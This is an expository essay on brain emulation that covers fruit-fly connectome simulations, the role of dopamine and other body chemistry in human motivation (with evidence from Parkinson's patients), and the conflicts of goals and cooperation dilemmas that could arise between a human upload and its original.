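| Vision | The trained model by Lappalainen and colleagues, whose output feeds into the brain model |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements | Existing NeuroMechFly controllers, slightly modified and trained to imitate walking flies |
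| Senses to brain | Known sensory neurons, with engineers choosing how strongly each event activates them |
| Brain to body | A few neurons with known roles, with engineers choosing how strongly each affects movement |

If a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the brain model's sugar neurons. It then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a handful of neurons. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, oDN1 sets forward speed, another starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body and work in groups. Eon's engineers compare reading only a few neurons to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. They also describe the visual activity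 in the video as somewhat "decorative", because it has little influence on what the fly does.

The brain model can start a walk and steer it, but it does not move the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps. Eon's simulated fly has none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a newsletter article from Preserving Hope, points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model and told the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk.

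In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a similar point with an intentionally absurd model that connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They fed signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained a separate network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual body walked like a fly. All the learning took place in the added network, and the researchers argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. The worm-driven robot described earlier had the same weakness, though in this model it was intentional.

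The sphinx does not show that the brain model in Eon's demonstration contributes nothing to the fly's behavior. Eon's engineers connected sugar, dust and movement to neurons that experimenters have linked to them in real flies, and the brain model had already passed tests on the feeding and grooming circuits. But the video adds little evidence to those tests. A better demonstration would repeat the video with shuffled connections, as Shiu and colleagues did in their test of MN9, and show that the fly no longer groomed or fed at the right times. In *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, told The Transmitter that without the details of Eon's method, nobody could tell whether its fly was more accurate than one with a random network. *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, in The Decoder, reported that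 Eon had released the code for the brain but not the code connecting it to the body.

The developers can reasonably make a more modest claim. Shiu's original model had no body, so its output could not change its next input. Eon joined the pieces into a loop in which several behaviours depend on the activity of one whole-brain model, without training that brain's connections. Eon's engineers call it a first step and say it does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Shiu told The Transmitter that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer the name "digital twin" or "embodied model".

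Andregg defends the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in levels. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap has levels too, but even a "species generic" emulation has to show the full range of a species' behaviour and learning. Eon's fly has a handful of behaviours and does not learn. Preserving Hope adds that if the fly counts as a partial upload, so did the models by Shiu and Lappalainen before Eon combined them.

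### The male fly and the video games

Newer maps include the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps one female's brain and cord together. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* in September, maps the male's. With these maps, a modeller can follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. The modeller still needs another source for the connections from those neurons to a virtual body's muscles.

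The male map may also help show where motives differ. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, reports that just under 5% of neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ in form from the female version, and that 12% differ in wiring. HHMI Janelia, which led the project, adds that the distinctive neurons are concentrated in the higher brain centres, while the sensory and motor ends are largely the same in both sexes. Males and females differ in courtship and aggression. A test of only simple responses near the senses and muscles could therefore miss much of what separates them.

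Alex Wormuth, one of the programmers who connected the male map to video games, described his version of the shooting game *Doom* in a post that Gizmodo quoted in *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the resulting activity operates the controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine cells "as reinforcement". This imitates how an animal learns from harm, but the network can learn from the stimulus only if the program also has a rule for how dopamine changes connections. In another programmer's *Super Mario 64*, Mario jumps around and keeps bumping into walls.

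Mineault looked for the source code of these projects and concluded that most of those he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer behind the demonstration of *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, acknowledged that it was overtrained on one song and did not work on others. The demonstration also made little use of what was on the screen. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own connections, and Mineault thinks the fly's wiring is "beside the point" in those cases. His more basic reason for denying that anyone has uploaded a fly is that a connectome lacks much of what a simulation needs. Still, he says that some of the experiments with more realistic learning may produce real science, and that the nerve cord could be a "game changer" for simulations with bodies.

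### From a reflex to a character

When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a response close to a bare impulse. Shiu and colleagues have shown that wiring can predict much of the circuit behind this response, but in a living fly it also depends on need. Shiu's group had earlier found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells just after them, and that thirst adjusts the water-sensing neurons. The model has neither hunger nor thirst. In the water experiments, the team dried the real flies out for three hours first. An operator could imitate thirst in the simulation by increasing the activity of the water-sensing neurons, but the operator would then be deciding when the fly wants to drink. The brain model also stays silent until someone stimulates it, so it offers no evidence about what a copied animal would set out to do on its own.

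The models by Shiu and Eon do not learn. Their connection strengths stay fixed, so the thousandth taste of sugar has on average the same effect as the first. Lappalainen and colleagues did adjust their model's parameters, but to find the settings of an adult visual system, not to simulate how a fly learns.

The evidence about individual character is weaker still. The FlyWire map came from one female, and Shiu and colleagues tested its predictions on other flies, many of them genetically altered. The predictions held because flies' brains are so alike. Their success is therefore good evidence that a connectome captures feeding and grooming circuits common to the species, but almost none about whether it captures what makes one fly different from another. Lappalainen's model could not capture individual differences even in principle, because the team assembled it from partial maps and repeated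 the same pattern across the eye. Januszewski and Jain note in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that, with maps of several flies, researchers can now begin to measure how much individuals vary.

In a better test, an experimenter would train two flies of the same strain, one to approach an odour and the other to avoid it, then map both brains and check whether each copy had its own fly's preference. The Carboncopies Foundation (2024) and Aspirational Neuroscience have promoted a contest to solve a related problem, decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses.

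Reproducing what an individual has learned matters much more for an uploaded human than for an uploaded fly. Mineault points out that wiring common to the species drives much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex. A model could get a person's sucking and blinking reflexes right by reproducing circuits that nearly everyone shares. Whether the copy kept its promises or controlled its temper would depend more on what that person had learned, and no fly model has yet reproduced anything that a particular fly learned.

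## How body chemistry turns goals into action

The simulated flies taste sugar when an operator activates their sugar neurons, but they are never hungry. People often want something before it arrives, and wanting it is not enough to make them act. Suppose a man has promised to help his sister move house on Saturday, and he wakes that morning after a bad night. He remembers the promise and means to keep it, thinks about the stairs and the boxes, resists the idea of claiming to have a headache, and eventually gets out of bed. Another man who is just as fond of his sister could fail at any of those steps.

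A wiring diagram of the brain leaves out chemicals and signals that partly determine what happens at each point, and some of these come from outside the brain.

| Step | What an emulation would have to supply besides the wiring |
| --- | --- |
| An urge or intention forms | Hunger, thirst and pain; sex and stress hormones; the dopamine response to a possible reward |
| The person weighs the effort | Dopamine; adenosine, which builds up while people are awake; signals of tiredness from the muscles |
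| The person holds back competing urges | Dopamine and noradrenaline in the frontal cortex; the effects of lost sleep, alcohol and stress |
| The act begins | Dopamine in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select and start movements |

The best human evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine-making cells gradually die, which slows their movement. Doctors prescribe levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. These drugs can change a patient's chemistry within hours, while most of the brain's wiring presumably stays the same.

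### Stronger urges on a Parkinson's drug

In 2010 Daniel Weintraub of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues published a study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They assessed each patient for four impulse control disorders: gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. Penn Medicine reports that 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist had at least one disorder, compared with 6.9% of patients not taking one. MDedge's *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD*, which covered an earlier conference presentation of the study, gives the rate of each disorder.

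| Disorder in the past six months | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| At least one disorder | 17.1% | 6.9% |

The gambling row counts only cases that meet the strict diagnosis. When milder problem gambling is included, the figure for agonist users is 6.4%, according to the conference abstract reprinted in CTV News' *Parkinson's drugs increase risk of impulse disorders*.

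The team assessed each patient at only one time, so this cross-sectional study cannot establish whether the drug or the disorder came first. The team also did not assign the drugs at random. Doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are also more prone to these disorders. HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease* lists other characteristics associated with the disorders, including smoking, being unmarried, living in the United States and having a family history of gambling problems. The link with agonists barely changed when the team adjusted for several such factors, but the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim paid for part of the work.

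Later evidence addresses some of these doubts. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) describes a French study that followed 411 patients for an average of about three years. The researchers estimated that 52% of patients who had ever used an agonist would develop an impulse control disorder within five years, compared with 12% of those who had never used one. The risk rose with dose and length of use. Of 30 patients with a disorder who stopped taking agonists, half were free of it a year later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, mention a man whose urge to smoke disappeared when he stopped one agonist and returned when he started another. As for the disease itself, *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* cites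 a study in which 17.5% of untreated patients screened positive on a questionnaire, about the same as healthy people, and none met the full criteria for a disorder. None of these studies was a randomised trial, but together they make it likely that the drugs cause many of the cases.

These urges can conflict with a person's values. MDedge describes a patient from a separate study by the Baltimore neurologist Howard Weiss, a churchgoer who said she didn't believe in gambling. When someone asked about lottery tickets, she admitted to spending $200 a week on them and said they were like a magnet. Another patient said he didn't gamble and had no reason to visit the race track, but his daughter had reported that he was spending large sums there. Weiss found 23 patients with a current or past disorder, and in 12 cases a relative supplied the information he needed to diagnose it. An upload with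 a similar imbalance might sincerely tell an interviewer that it disapproves of gambling, so its bank statements would be better evidence of what it does.

The results also indicate how much chemical detail an emulation might need. According to MDedge, 14% of patients taking an agonist without levodopa had a disorder, compared with 7% of those taking levodopa without an agonist. Both treatments increase dopamine signalling. One possible reason for the difference is that the two most common agonists bind far more strongly to D3 dopamine receptors than to D2 receptors, as Zhang and colleagues report. A program that tracked only an overall dopamine level could not represent this difference, and would also need to track which receptors each cell carries.

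Even so, about five in six of the agonist users had none of the four disorders. Anthony Lang, one of the study's researchers, told CTV News that the drug needs "fertile ground", such as a genetic predisposition. The same chemical error might therefore leave one upload much like its original and bankrupt another. A builder who tested a method on one volunteer would learn little about its effect on the next.

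### What effort costs

Dopamine also affects how hard people and animals will work for something they want. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats could press a lever repeatedly for food they preferred or eat freely available ordinary chow. When researchers blocked or depleted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, the rats pressed less and ate more chow. In maze versions of the task, rats avoided climbing a barrier to reach the larger reward but could still tell the rewards apart. On this evidence, dopamine affects how hard an animal will work for food more than how much it enjoys it.

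Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2015), in *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, tested the same idea in 26 patients. Each patient came in twice, about a week apart, once on their usual medication and once after going without it overnight. Each offer appeared on a screen as an apple tree with 1 to 15 apples, along with the grip strength needed to win them, from 60% to 110% of the patient's own maximum. Patients could accept or refuse, and they had to squeeze a handle for only half of the offers they accepted, which limited fatigue.

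For each number of apples, the team estimated the effort at which a patient was equally likely to accept or refuse. On a scale of six effort levels, this point averaged 4.34 on medication and 3.89 off it, or about 93% and 89% of maximum grip strength. Patients' maximum grip was about the same on both days, so the difference was not simply due to greater strength. They also didn't accept more of the offers that demanded 110% of their maximum, as they might have if the drugs had made them reckless.

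A simple formula illustrates how a person might want the same thing on both days but act on only one of them:

value of acting = R − kE²

R is how much the reward is worth to the person, E is the effort it takes, and k is how heavily effort counts against it. The person acts if R − kE² is above zero. Because E is squared, doubling the effort quadruples the amount subtracted. With R = 10 and E = 6, a k of 0.4 gives 10 − 14.4 = −4.4, and the person stays in bed. With the same reward and effort, a k of 0.1 gives 10 − 3.6 = 6.4, and the person gets up.

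A fourfold difference in k is far larger than anything Chong's patients showed. If the formula described them, the medication would have reduced k by only about a tenth. But that is enough to change a close decision. With the same R and E, the person acts whenever k is below about 0.28, so lowering k from 0.29 to 0.26 turns a refusal into an acceptance. An upload with slightly wrong chemistry might nearly always act like the original when a task is clearly worth the effort or clearly not, but differ on closer decisions, such as whether to do chores, exercise or make a difficult phone call.

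The choices alone can't show whether dopamine made effort less off-putting or reward more attractive, because multiplying R by a number has the same effect on whether someone accepts as dividing k by it. Periche-Tomas and colleagues note that some researchers think dopamine mainly signals how much a future reward is worth. They also describe mental-effort experiments in which methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine and noradrenaline, made healthy people more willing to take on demanding tasks by giving the benefits more weight relative to the drawbacks. An upload that was too attracted to rewards could make the same choices in a grip test as one that was too little deterred by effort. But the first might also gamble more, while the second's error would make no difference to a bet that takes one click.

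*Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease* (Talbot, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that body chemistry may affect a person's values as well as their energy. In the study, 37 patients chose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handle for two to ten credits. The credits went towards the patient's own bonus on half the trials and to a stranger on the other half. The patient had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from behind a door. Patients worked harder for themselves than for the stranger, as healthy people did. But medication increased their willingness to work for the stranger relative to their willingness to work for themselves.

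The experiment cannot show whether the medicated patients cared more about the stranger or cared the same amount and found helping less of a burden. Either way, someone who met an under-medicated upload might judge it more selfish than its original.

Motivation also depends on chemicals other than dopamine. Rats worked less when researchers activated adenosine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, and drugs that block those receptors restored effort that dopamine blockers had reduced. (Caffeine also blocks adenosine receptors.) Periche-Tomas and colleagues say that serotonin, noradrenaline, acetylcholine and metabolic signals affect motivation too, and that similar losses of motivation can have different causes. An engineer therefore could not assume that a listless upload needed more dopamine, and adding more could even reduce its effort. *From movement to motivation* cites an animal study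 in which low doses of amphetamine, which releases dopamine, increased high-effort choices and higher doses reduced them.

These experiments are also a limited guide to uploads. Chong's patients lacked part of their dopamine supply but still had everything else a living brain and body provide. A poorly made emulation might get a dozen chemicals wrong at once, and no group of patients has that condition.

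### Holding back an urge and starting to act

The man who made the promise also has to resist using a headache as an excuse. According to Zhang and colleagues, the prefrontal cortex inhibits the brain's reward system, and nearby areas help people evaluate a reward and choose a suitable response. One hypothesis about the Parkinson's cases is that the drugs overstimulate these frontal areas and weaken their control. Patients with impulse disorders who take agonists are more inclined to choose a small reward now over a larger one later, and they learn less from bad outcomes.

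Evidence for a general loss of control is mixed. Some researchers found that patients with these disorders did worse on tests of working memory or other frontal functions, while others found no difference from patients without them. A person can give in because the urge became stronger or because restraint became weaker, and an observer would see the same purchase either way. The difference matters to someone building an upload, who might try to stop it from overspending by weakening all its urges and also make it lose interest in its friends.

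Even after someone has decided to act, chemistry affects how vigorously they do it. In *The role of dopamine in dynamic effort-reward integration*, researchers gave people levodopa and had them pursue rewards that changed from moment to moment. The participants applied more force when the reward was high, without being aware of it. An upload could likewise put too little effort into something it had decided to do, without noticing.

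Strengthening people's intentions tends to change their behaviour less than it changes the intentions themselves. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a comparison group, then measured what both groups did. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention to act than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%.

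In older studies, the average correlation between what people intend and what they do was 0.53, which accounts for 28% of the variation in behaviour (McDermott, 2016). But people may intend to run because they already run, so a correlation can overstate how much a new intention would change behaviour. Prestwich (2015) concludes from the experiments that people's intentions control their behaviour less than the correlations suggested.

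Chemistry is only one reason for this gap. People also forget, run out of time or find the shop closed, and the meta-analysis does not separate the effects of these causes. It also describes groups, while an upload would have to match one person, including that person's failures to act on their intentions. If someone had meant to learn Italian for fifteen years without doing it, an upload that became fluent within months would be an inaccurate copy.

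### An upload without fatigue, hunger or pain

Engineers might leave fatigue out of an upload because few people would want it. In the effort formula, suppose the original's k is 0.15 in the morning and 0.35 late at night. A task with a reward of 10 and an effort of 6 is then worth 4.6 in the morning and −2.6 at night. An upload whose k stayed at 0.15 would start the task at 11 p.m., when the original would have left it for the next day. The upload would still care about the same things, but after a year it might have finished several times as much work and continued quarrels that the original would have been too tired to pursue.

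Removing all fatigue from an emulation could be hard. Some fatigue comes from the muscles, but some arises in the brain, where adenosine builds up during waking hours. An emulation detailed enough to reproduce a person's motivation might still get tired unless someone interfered with its adenosine, which could affect its effort throughout the day.

Hunger gives people goals as well as making them irritable. Without it, an upload would have no bodily reason to stop for lunch, though it might still want to eat with friends. Pain makes people cautious, and people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. An upload without pain might take physical risks that its original would have refused. It is hard to say whether this would be a change of character, because the risk to a virtual hand is smaller.

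The alternative is to give the upload simulated needs that follow the original's daily pattern, so that it becomes hungry before lunch, tired at night and sore after a long walk. This would probably preserve the original's behavior better, provided the signals reached the same circuits in the same way. The food being virtual would not matter much. The patients in Chong and colleagues' study squeezed a handle for cartoon apples, without being paid, and still accepted harder work when offered more apples.

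However, someone would be able to adjust an upload's simulated needs. An employer could reduce its fatigue before a deadline without changing its beliefs or commitments, and the upload might ask for this. The Parkinson's patients show how such adjustments could go wrong even with good intentions. Their doctors prescribed agonists to help them move, but some patients started gambling. Mary Martin, a patient who spoke to CTV News, said that her drug got her out of a wheelchair but also made her gamble obsessively. She wouldn't give up the drug. Uploads might face similar trade-offs, and some would presumably accept them.

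### A cortex that reasons without the rest

People depend on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, for language, planning and much of their reasoning. Its structure is fairly uniform, so engineers might manage to emulate it before the more varied structures underneath. An emulated cortex would also be easier to test, because it is much easier to check whether an upload solves an equation than whether it gets angry at the right moments and by the right amount.

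Builders might stop once an upload's reasoning worked, leaving out structures below the cortex that affect motivation and emotion. Many of the cells that supply dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline lie in the brainstem. The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones, and the amygdala, which is important in fear and other emotions, also lie below the cortex. The usual argument that uploads would be humane assumes that they would contain whatever makes humans care about one another and hold back from harm, so it fails if builders leave some of that out. A partial copy might remember its original's kind acts and be able to explain why they were right, yet have no motivation to act kindly itself.

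The Parkinson's studies partly support this worry. The disease damages cells in the midbrain, and drugs that act on dopamine can change what and whom patients will work for, and which urges they follow, with no obvious loss of reasoning. Chong and colleagues excluded anyone with cognitive impairment and still found that medication changed their patients' choices. But a change in willingness to squeeze a handle is much smaller than ceasing to care, and the same studies suggest that the cortex also plays a role in motivation. Its prefrontal areas help to restrain urges, so an emulated cortex might keep some of the original's habits of restraint, though it would be acting on unfamiliar signals or on none.

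Such an upload also may not be dangerous. Mandelbaum predicted that a copy without the relevant chemistry would act like a sloth, and a cortex with nothing to drive it might do nothing. The greater danger may come when engineers try to fix this. Engineers who wanted a useful worker could add an artificial source of motivation and adjust it until the upload did its job. The upload would then have the original person's memories and intelligence, but its drive would come from the engineers. Friends who recognised its jokes could easily overestimate how much of the person remained.

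Nobody has built an upload from a human brain, so there is no direct evidence about which way it would fail. Testers could give an upload chances to help others when doing so would leave it worse off, or to take something it wanted when nobody seemed to be looking, and compare its choices with records of what the original did.

### Whether values need a living body

A more general objection to uploading is that human values depend on having a body. The argument is that people love because they once depended on others to survive, and admire courage because bodies are easily injured. A program that cannot starve or bleed would have no use for these attitudes, so on this view it would not share them, however accurately it copied the brain.

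People with spinal cord injuries are a partial test. A complete injury high in the neck stops a person from moving their limbs and from feeling most of the body below it. People with such injuries still love their families and keep their word, which suggests that values don't depend from moment to moment on those movements and sensations. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether emotions such as fear and anger weaken after a cord injury, but even if they do, weaker feelings need not change what someone cares about. People who have been paralysed all their lives also form attachments and moral convictions, so nobody needs to have walked or used their hands to acquire them.

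But paralysis leaves much of the body's influence in place. Hormones still reach the brain through the blood. The vagus nerve still carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, because it does not pass through the spinal cord. A high spinal injury disrupts the brain's control of adrenaline release, but the adrenal glands still produce cortisol, and the person still gets hungry and tired. So the evidence counts strongly against the claim that values require a body that moves and feels normally. We can infer much less from it about a brain with no body at all, because no such person has ever lived.

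A steady supply of cocaine or alcohol would change how a person behaves, even though the brain started out the same. Defenders of the objection sometimes point this out, and it is a good reason to give an upload the right inputs. But cocaine has its effect by acting on the brain, so an emulation that included the relevant chemistry could reproduce that effect without any cocaine. The same should hold for cortisol or a signal from an empty stomach. As far as conduct goes, the upload needs nothing from a body except its influence on the brain, so a short program could replace the adrenal gland if someone knew how to write it.

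An attitude can also last long after the need it grew from has gone. Adults still love parents they no longer depend on for food. An upload that started with its original's attachments would probably keep them at first, although years without hunger, injury or ageing might gradually change what it cared about.

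## Whose goals a copy pursues

Suppose engineers get the wiring, the chemistry and the bodily signals right, and the upload wakes with every goal its original had. The two could still come into conflict within a day, because some goals refer to the person who has them. Anyone can achieve an impersonal goal such as "that the theorem be proved", but "that I prove the theorem" is a *self-referring goal*, which philosophers call indexical. The word "I" in it refers to whoever is thinking it, so the same goal requires the original to prove the theorem in one case and the upload to prove it in the other.

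Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asks how people come to care specially about themselves, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description. A commenter suggests that people point at themselves, and compares this to a number that gives the location of some data in a computer's files. The number still leads to the same data if you move the whole computer, but it leads to something else if you copy it to a computer with different files. If people's selfish goals instead contained a fixed description of one body and life history, copying would leave the target unchanged, and an upload would want good things for its original.

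### Four goals after copying

Ines is a mathematician with a house and a ten-year-old daughter. Imagine that technicians copy her brain without harming her. (Two uploads made from one destructive scan would have most of the same conflicts with each other that Ines and her copy have.) At the moment of copying, Ines has four goals.

Ines and her upload both want a certain theorem to be proved, so they have good reason to cooperate and can divide the work. If Ines dies, the upload still wants the proof but no longer has her help.

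Suppose Ines wants a theorem proved and also wants to be the one who proves it, and her upload wants the same. While both exist, each would like to finish first, and either might keep a good idea to herself, though they could agree to share credit. If Ines no longer exists, the upload has no rival, and whether it can give Ines what she wanted depends on what she meant. It can if she hoped before the scan that someone with her memories and skill would prove the theorem, but not if she meant that the original Ines would prove it.

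Ines and her upload both want Ines's daughter to be safe. "My daughter" refers to the same child whichever of them says it, so this goal works like an impersonal one, and they would cooperate on it. If each also wants to be the one who reads to the girl at night, they might have to share her time. If Ines were gone, the upload would be the only one with a mother's memories of the girl, and would probably try harder to stay in her life.

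Finally, she wants to live in her house, which the upload also remembers buying. They could share it if the upload had a robot body, or the upload might accept a virtual replica, but if each wants the house to herself, they will compete for it. If the original has died, the upload would compete with her heirs instead, and a court would have to decide whether the upload owns anything.

The upload in this story is an accurate copy. It claims the house because Ines would do the same in its position, so the quarrel isn't evidence that the engineers made a mistake.

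### The case for expecting a copy to care

How bitter the quarrel gets depends partly on whether the two care about each other. The 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* considers this for an upload that runs faster than its original. Its author is looking for a case in which a more capable agent reliably wants what a less capable one wants, and suspects that an upload and its original may be essentially the only one. He distinguishes two claims:

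- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: the two can want almost exactly the same things. The upload could even act for the original's wishes as they stood before the scan, with no special concern for its own welfare.

The author is confident that the weak claim is true, and thinks the strong claim is approximately true of some people but not others. If the strong claim held for Ines, her upload would leave her the house. If only the weak claim held, her upload might take the house but make sure she had somewhere pleasant to live.

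His reasons come mostly from how he expects to feel. He cares about his future selves roughly equally whether they run on neurons or on a computer, and thinks this would be almost as true after a split. As an upload, he would feel sentimental about his original, and as the original, he would root for the more capable upload. Both would want to protect the same family and friends, and to learn whether P = NP, an open problem about what computers can solve quickly.

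He also wants to take part in these projects himself. He thinks an upload's efforts would satisfy that wish for the original to a substantial degree, though he concedes that it's unclear how far. This works only if one can "re-center" the person's values on the upload, so that the upload's actions count as the person's own. He accepts that re-centering can fail when values are highly indexical. At the other extreme, a completely selfless altruist would have almost nothing to re-center, and might be served just as well by an upload of a like-minded friend.

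The essay gives counterexamples to its own view. If the original forced the upload to work constantly for no reward, the upload might break out and take over the original's life, which it would remember as its own. Torture could probably make almost any upload act against its original. The author thinks torture would be a very small share of the possible scenarios, and that some people's uploads would be sentimental enough to serve their originals in nearly all circumstances.

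### How well the case holds up

Much of this rests on one man's prediction of how he would behave. He says he would not exploit his emulation, and he doesn't think that, as an emulation, he would scheme against his original. He says he already practises, half-seriously, by not squashing bugs. He doesn't defend the weak claim further because he has never seen a solid argument against it. But he made his prediction when no copy was claiming his property, and people often fail to do what they intend.

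He may also be unusual. One commenter describes a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. An upload of that man might well see its original as just another person, and so place no moral value on him either. Another commenter asks about people who want power for themselves and would get no satisfaction from a copy having it. The author had already accepted that strong sufficiency fails for some people, but nobody knows how many.

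A prediction made before the scan may also fail because the copy will know something the original didn't. The author says he feels sentimental about his original when he imagines not knowing which of the two he will become, but after the scan each of them can find out. A comment under Wei Dai's post shows how this could change a choice. Someone who cares only about her own pleasure is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, she wants the chooser to give the other copy two units, since both copies are her future and that option produces more pleasure. The chooser is an accurate copy and just as selfish, but it now knows which copy it is, so its preference reverses and it takes the one unit.

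The commenter concludes that she would want to become a different kind of agent before the copying. A real person can't easily do that, but Ines could sign an agreement about the house before the scan, and an accurate upload would feel about as bound by it as she does.

The most persistent objection in the essay's discussion is that values change over time. A commenter says his have changed over the past ten years, so a copy running much faster than him would quickly diverge. The author replies that people usually endorse such changes, and that he feels protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago. The commenter answers that of course people approve of the values they now have, and that he can imagine a version of himself hundreds of years from now that he would find horrifying. The author's reply is also weak because a living original, unlike a past self, can make demands on the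 copy and compete with it for their house.

The author expects drift. He thinks an upload would have to keep studying its original to know what she wanted, and that strong sufficiency would usually decay into weak sufficiency or something worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit's work also gives a reason to expect concern to fade. According to *Never forget where you came from*, a lecture summary of his view, the psychological connections that might justify concern for our future selves come in degrees and weaken with time. By that measure, an upload would be very close to its original on the first day and less close every year. But Parfit's argument is about what concern is justified, and people's feelings may not follow it.

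An original might also mistreat its upload. The author grants that "no law of nature forces you to cooperate with your emulation", and the original may well control the computer. A commenter worries that people could run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they like to them, undetected. If that became common, forced labour and torture would no longer be rare exceptions. The author replies that early uploads could help shape the culture and regulations, but this is a political hope and provides little evidence of how an abused upload would behave.

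The weak claim, that a copy would care at least a little about the original, still seems likely for most people in decent conditions. It would be strange for a copy to remember being Ines, love her daughter and not mind at all what happened to Ines. But a copy can care about the original and still have serious conflicts with her, just as brothers who are fond of each other sometimes go to court over their parents' house.

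### The dilemma between exact copies

Copies might have a reason to cooperate even if they care nothing for each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes a version in which two separated people can each take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other declines the $1,000. The table shows what you would get.

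| | The other declines | The other takes $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You decline | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the other player does, taking the money leaves you $1,000 better off. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, changes the players to a deterministic program and its perfect copy, far apart but receiving exactly the same inputs. Each wants money only for itself. Barring a malfunction, they must choose alike, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. They therefore get $1 million each if they decline the money or $1,000 each if they take it, and Carlsmith thinks that taking it would be "totally crazy". *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people may favour cooperating with an atom-by-atom twin partly out of sympathy. Carlsmith's players have no sympathy for each other, so his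 argument can't rely on it.

Lewis considered replicas of this kind, including "a pattern of bits in a computer", and still thought it rational to take the thousand, no matter how similar the two players were or how sure they were of making the same choice. One player's choice has no effect on the other's, so each would have been $1,000 poorer for declining. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, in which acts are evaluated by their effects. Carlsmith thinks a chooser must also consider what the act reveals about the copy's choice. Leslie (1991) likewise objects that Lewis didn't accept what his own points implied. Leslie argues that if someone really is your double, he must throw a stone when you do. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" his throw, and considers it as good as true causation for ensuring that things get done.

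Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but we can predict what uploads would do without settling that if we know how the original reasons. Identical reasoning guarantees only that the copies act alike, and they cooperate if the original would have cooperated with a copy. Two exact copies of Lewis, for example, would each take the thousand and forgo a million.

For people who reason as Carlsmith does, Lewis worked out how reliable a replica has to be. Let a be the probability that the copy takes the money if you take it, and b the probability that the copy declines if you decline. Then your expected winnings are:

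decline: b × $1,000,000

take: (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Declining is better when the average of a and b is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. Here r is 0.001, so the average only has to exceed 0.5005, which even a poor replica might achieve. But your choice has to be evidence of the copy's. If the copy would take the money whatever you did, then a is 1, b is 0 and the average is exactly 0.5.

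The threshold is low because the prizes are so unequal. If each player could take $500,000 instead of $1,000, the average would have to exceed 0.75, and at $900,000 it would have to exceed 0.95. If an upload and its original were arguing over something each wanted nearly as much as the other's cooperation, each one's choice would have to be a very reliable guide to the other's.

### When the copies stop matching

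Carlsmith does not think the copies have to be perfect. Their choices might still be strongly correlated despite small copying errors, different-colored hats, or a little randomness. It would matter more if one player saw a light indicating that the other had already chosen. Some people who would otherwise cooperate would then reason that the other player's choice was already fixed, and take the money. In that case, their choice is weaker evidence of what a copy did without seeing the light.

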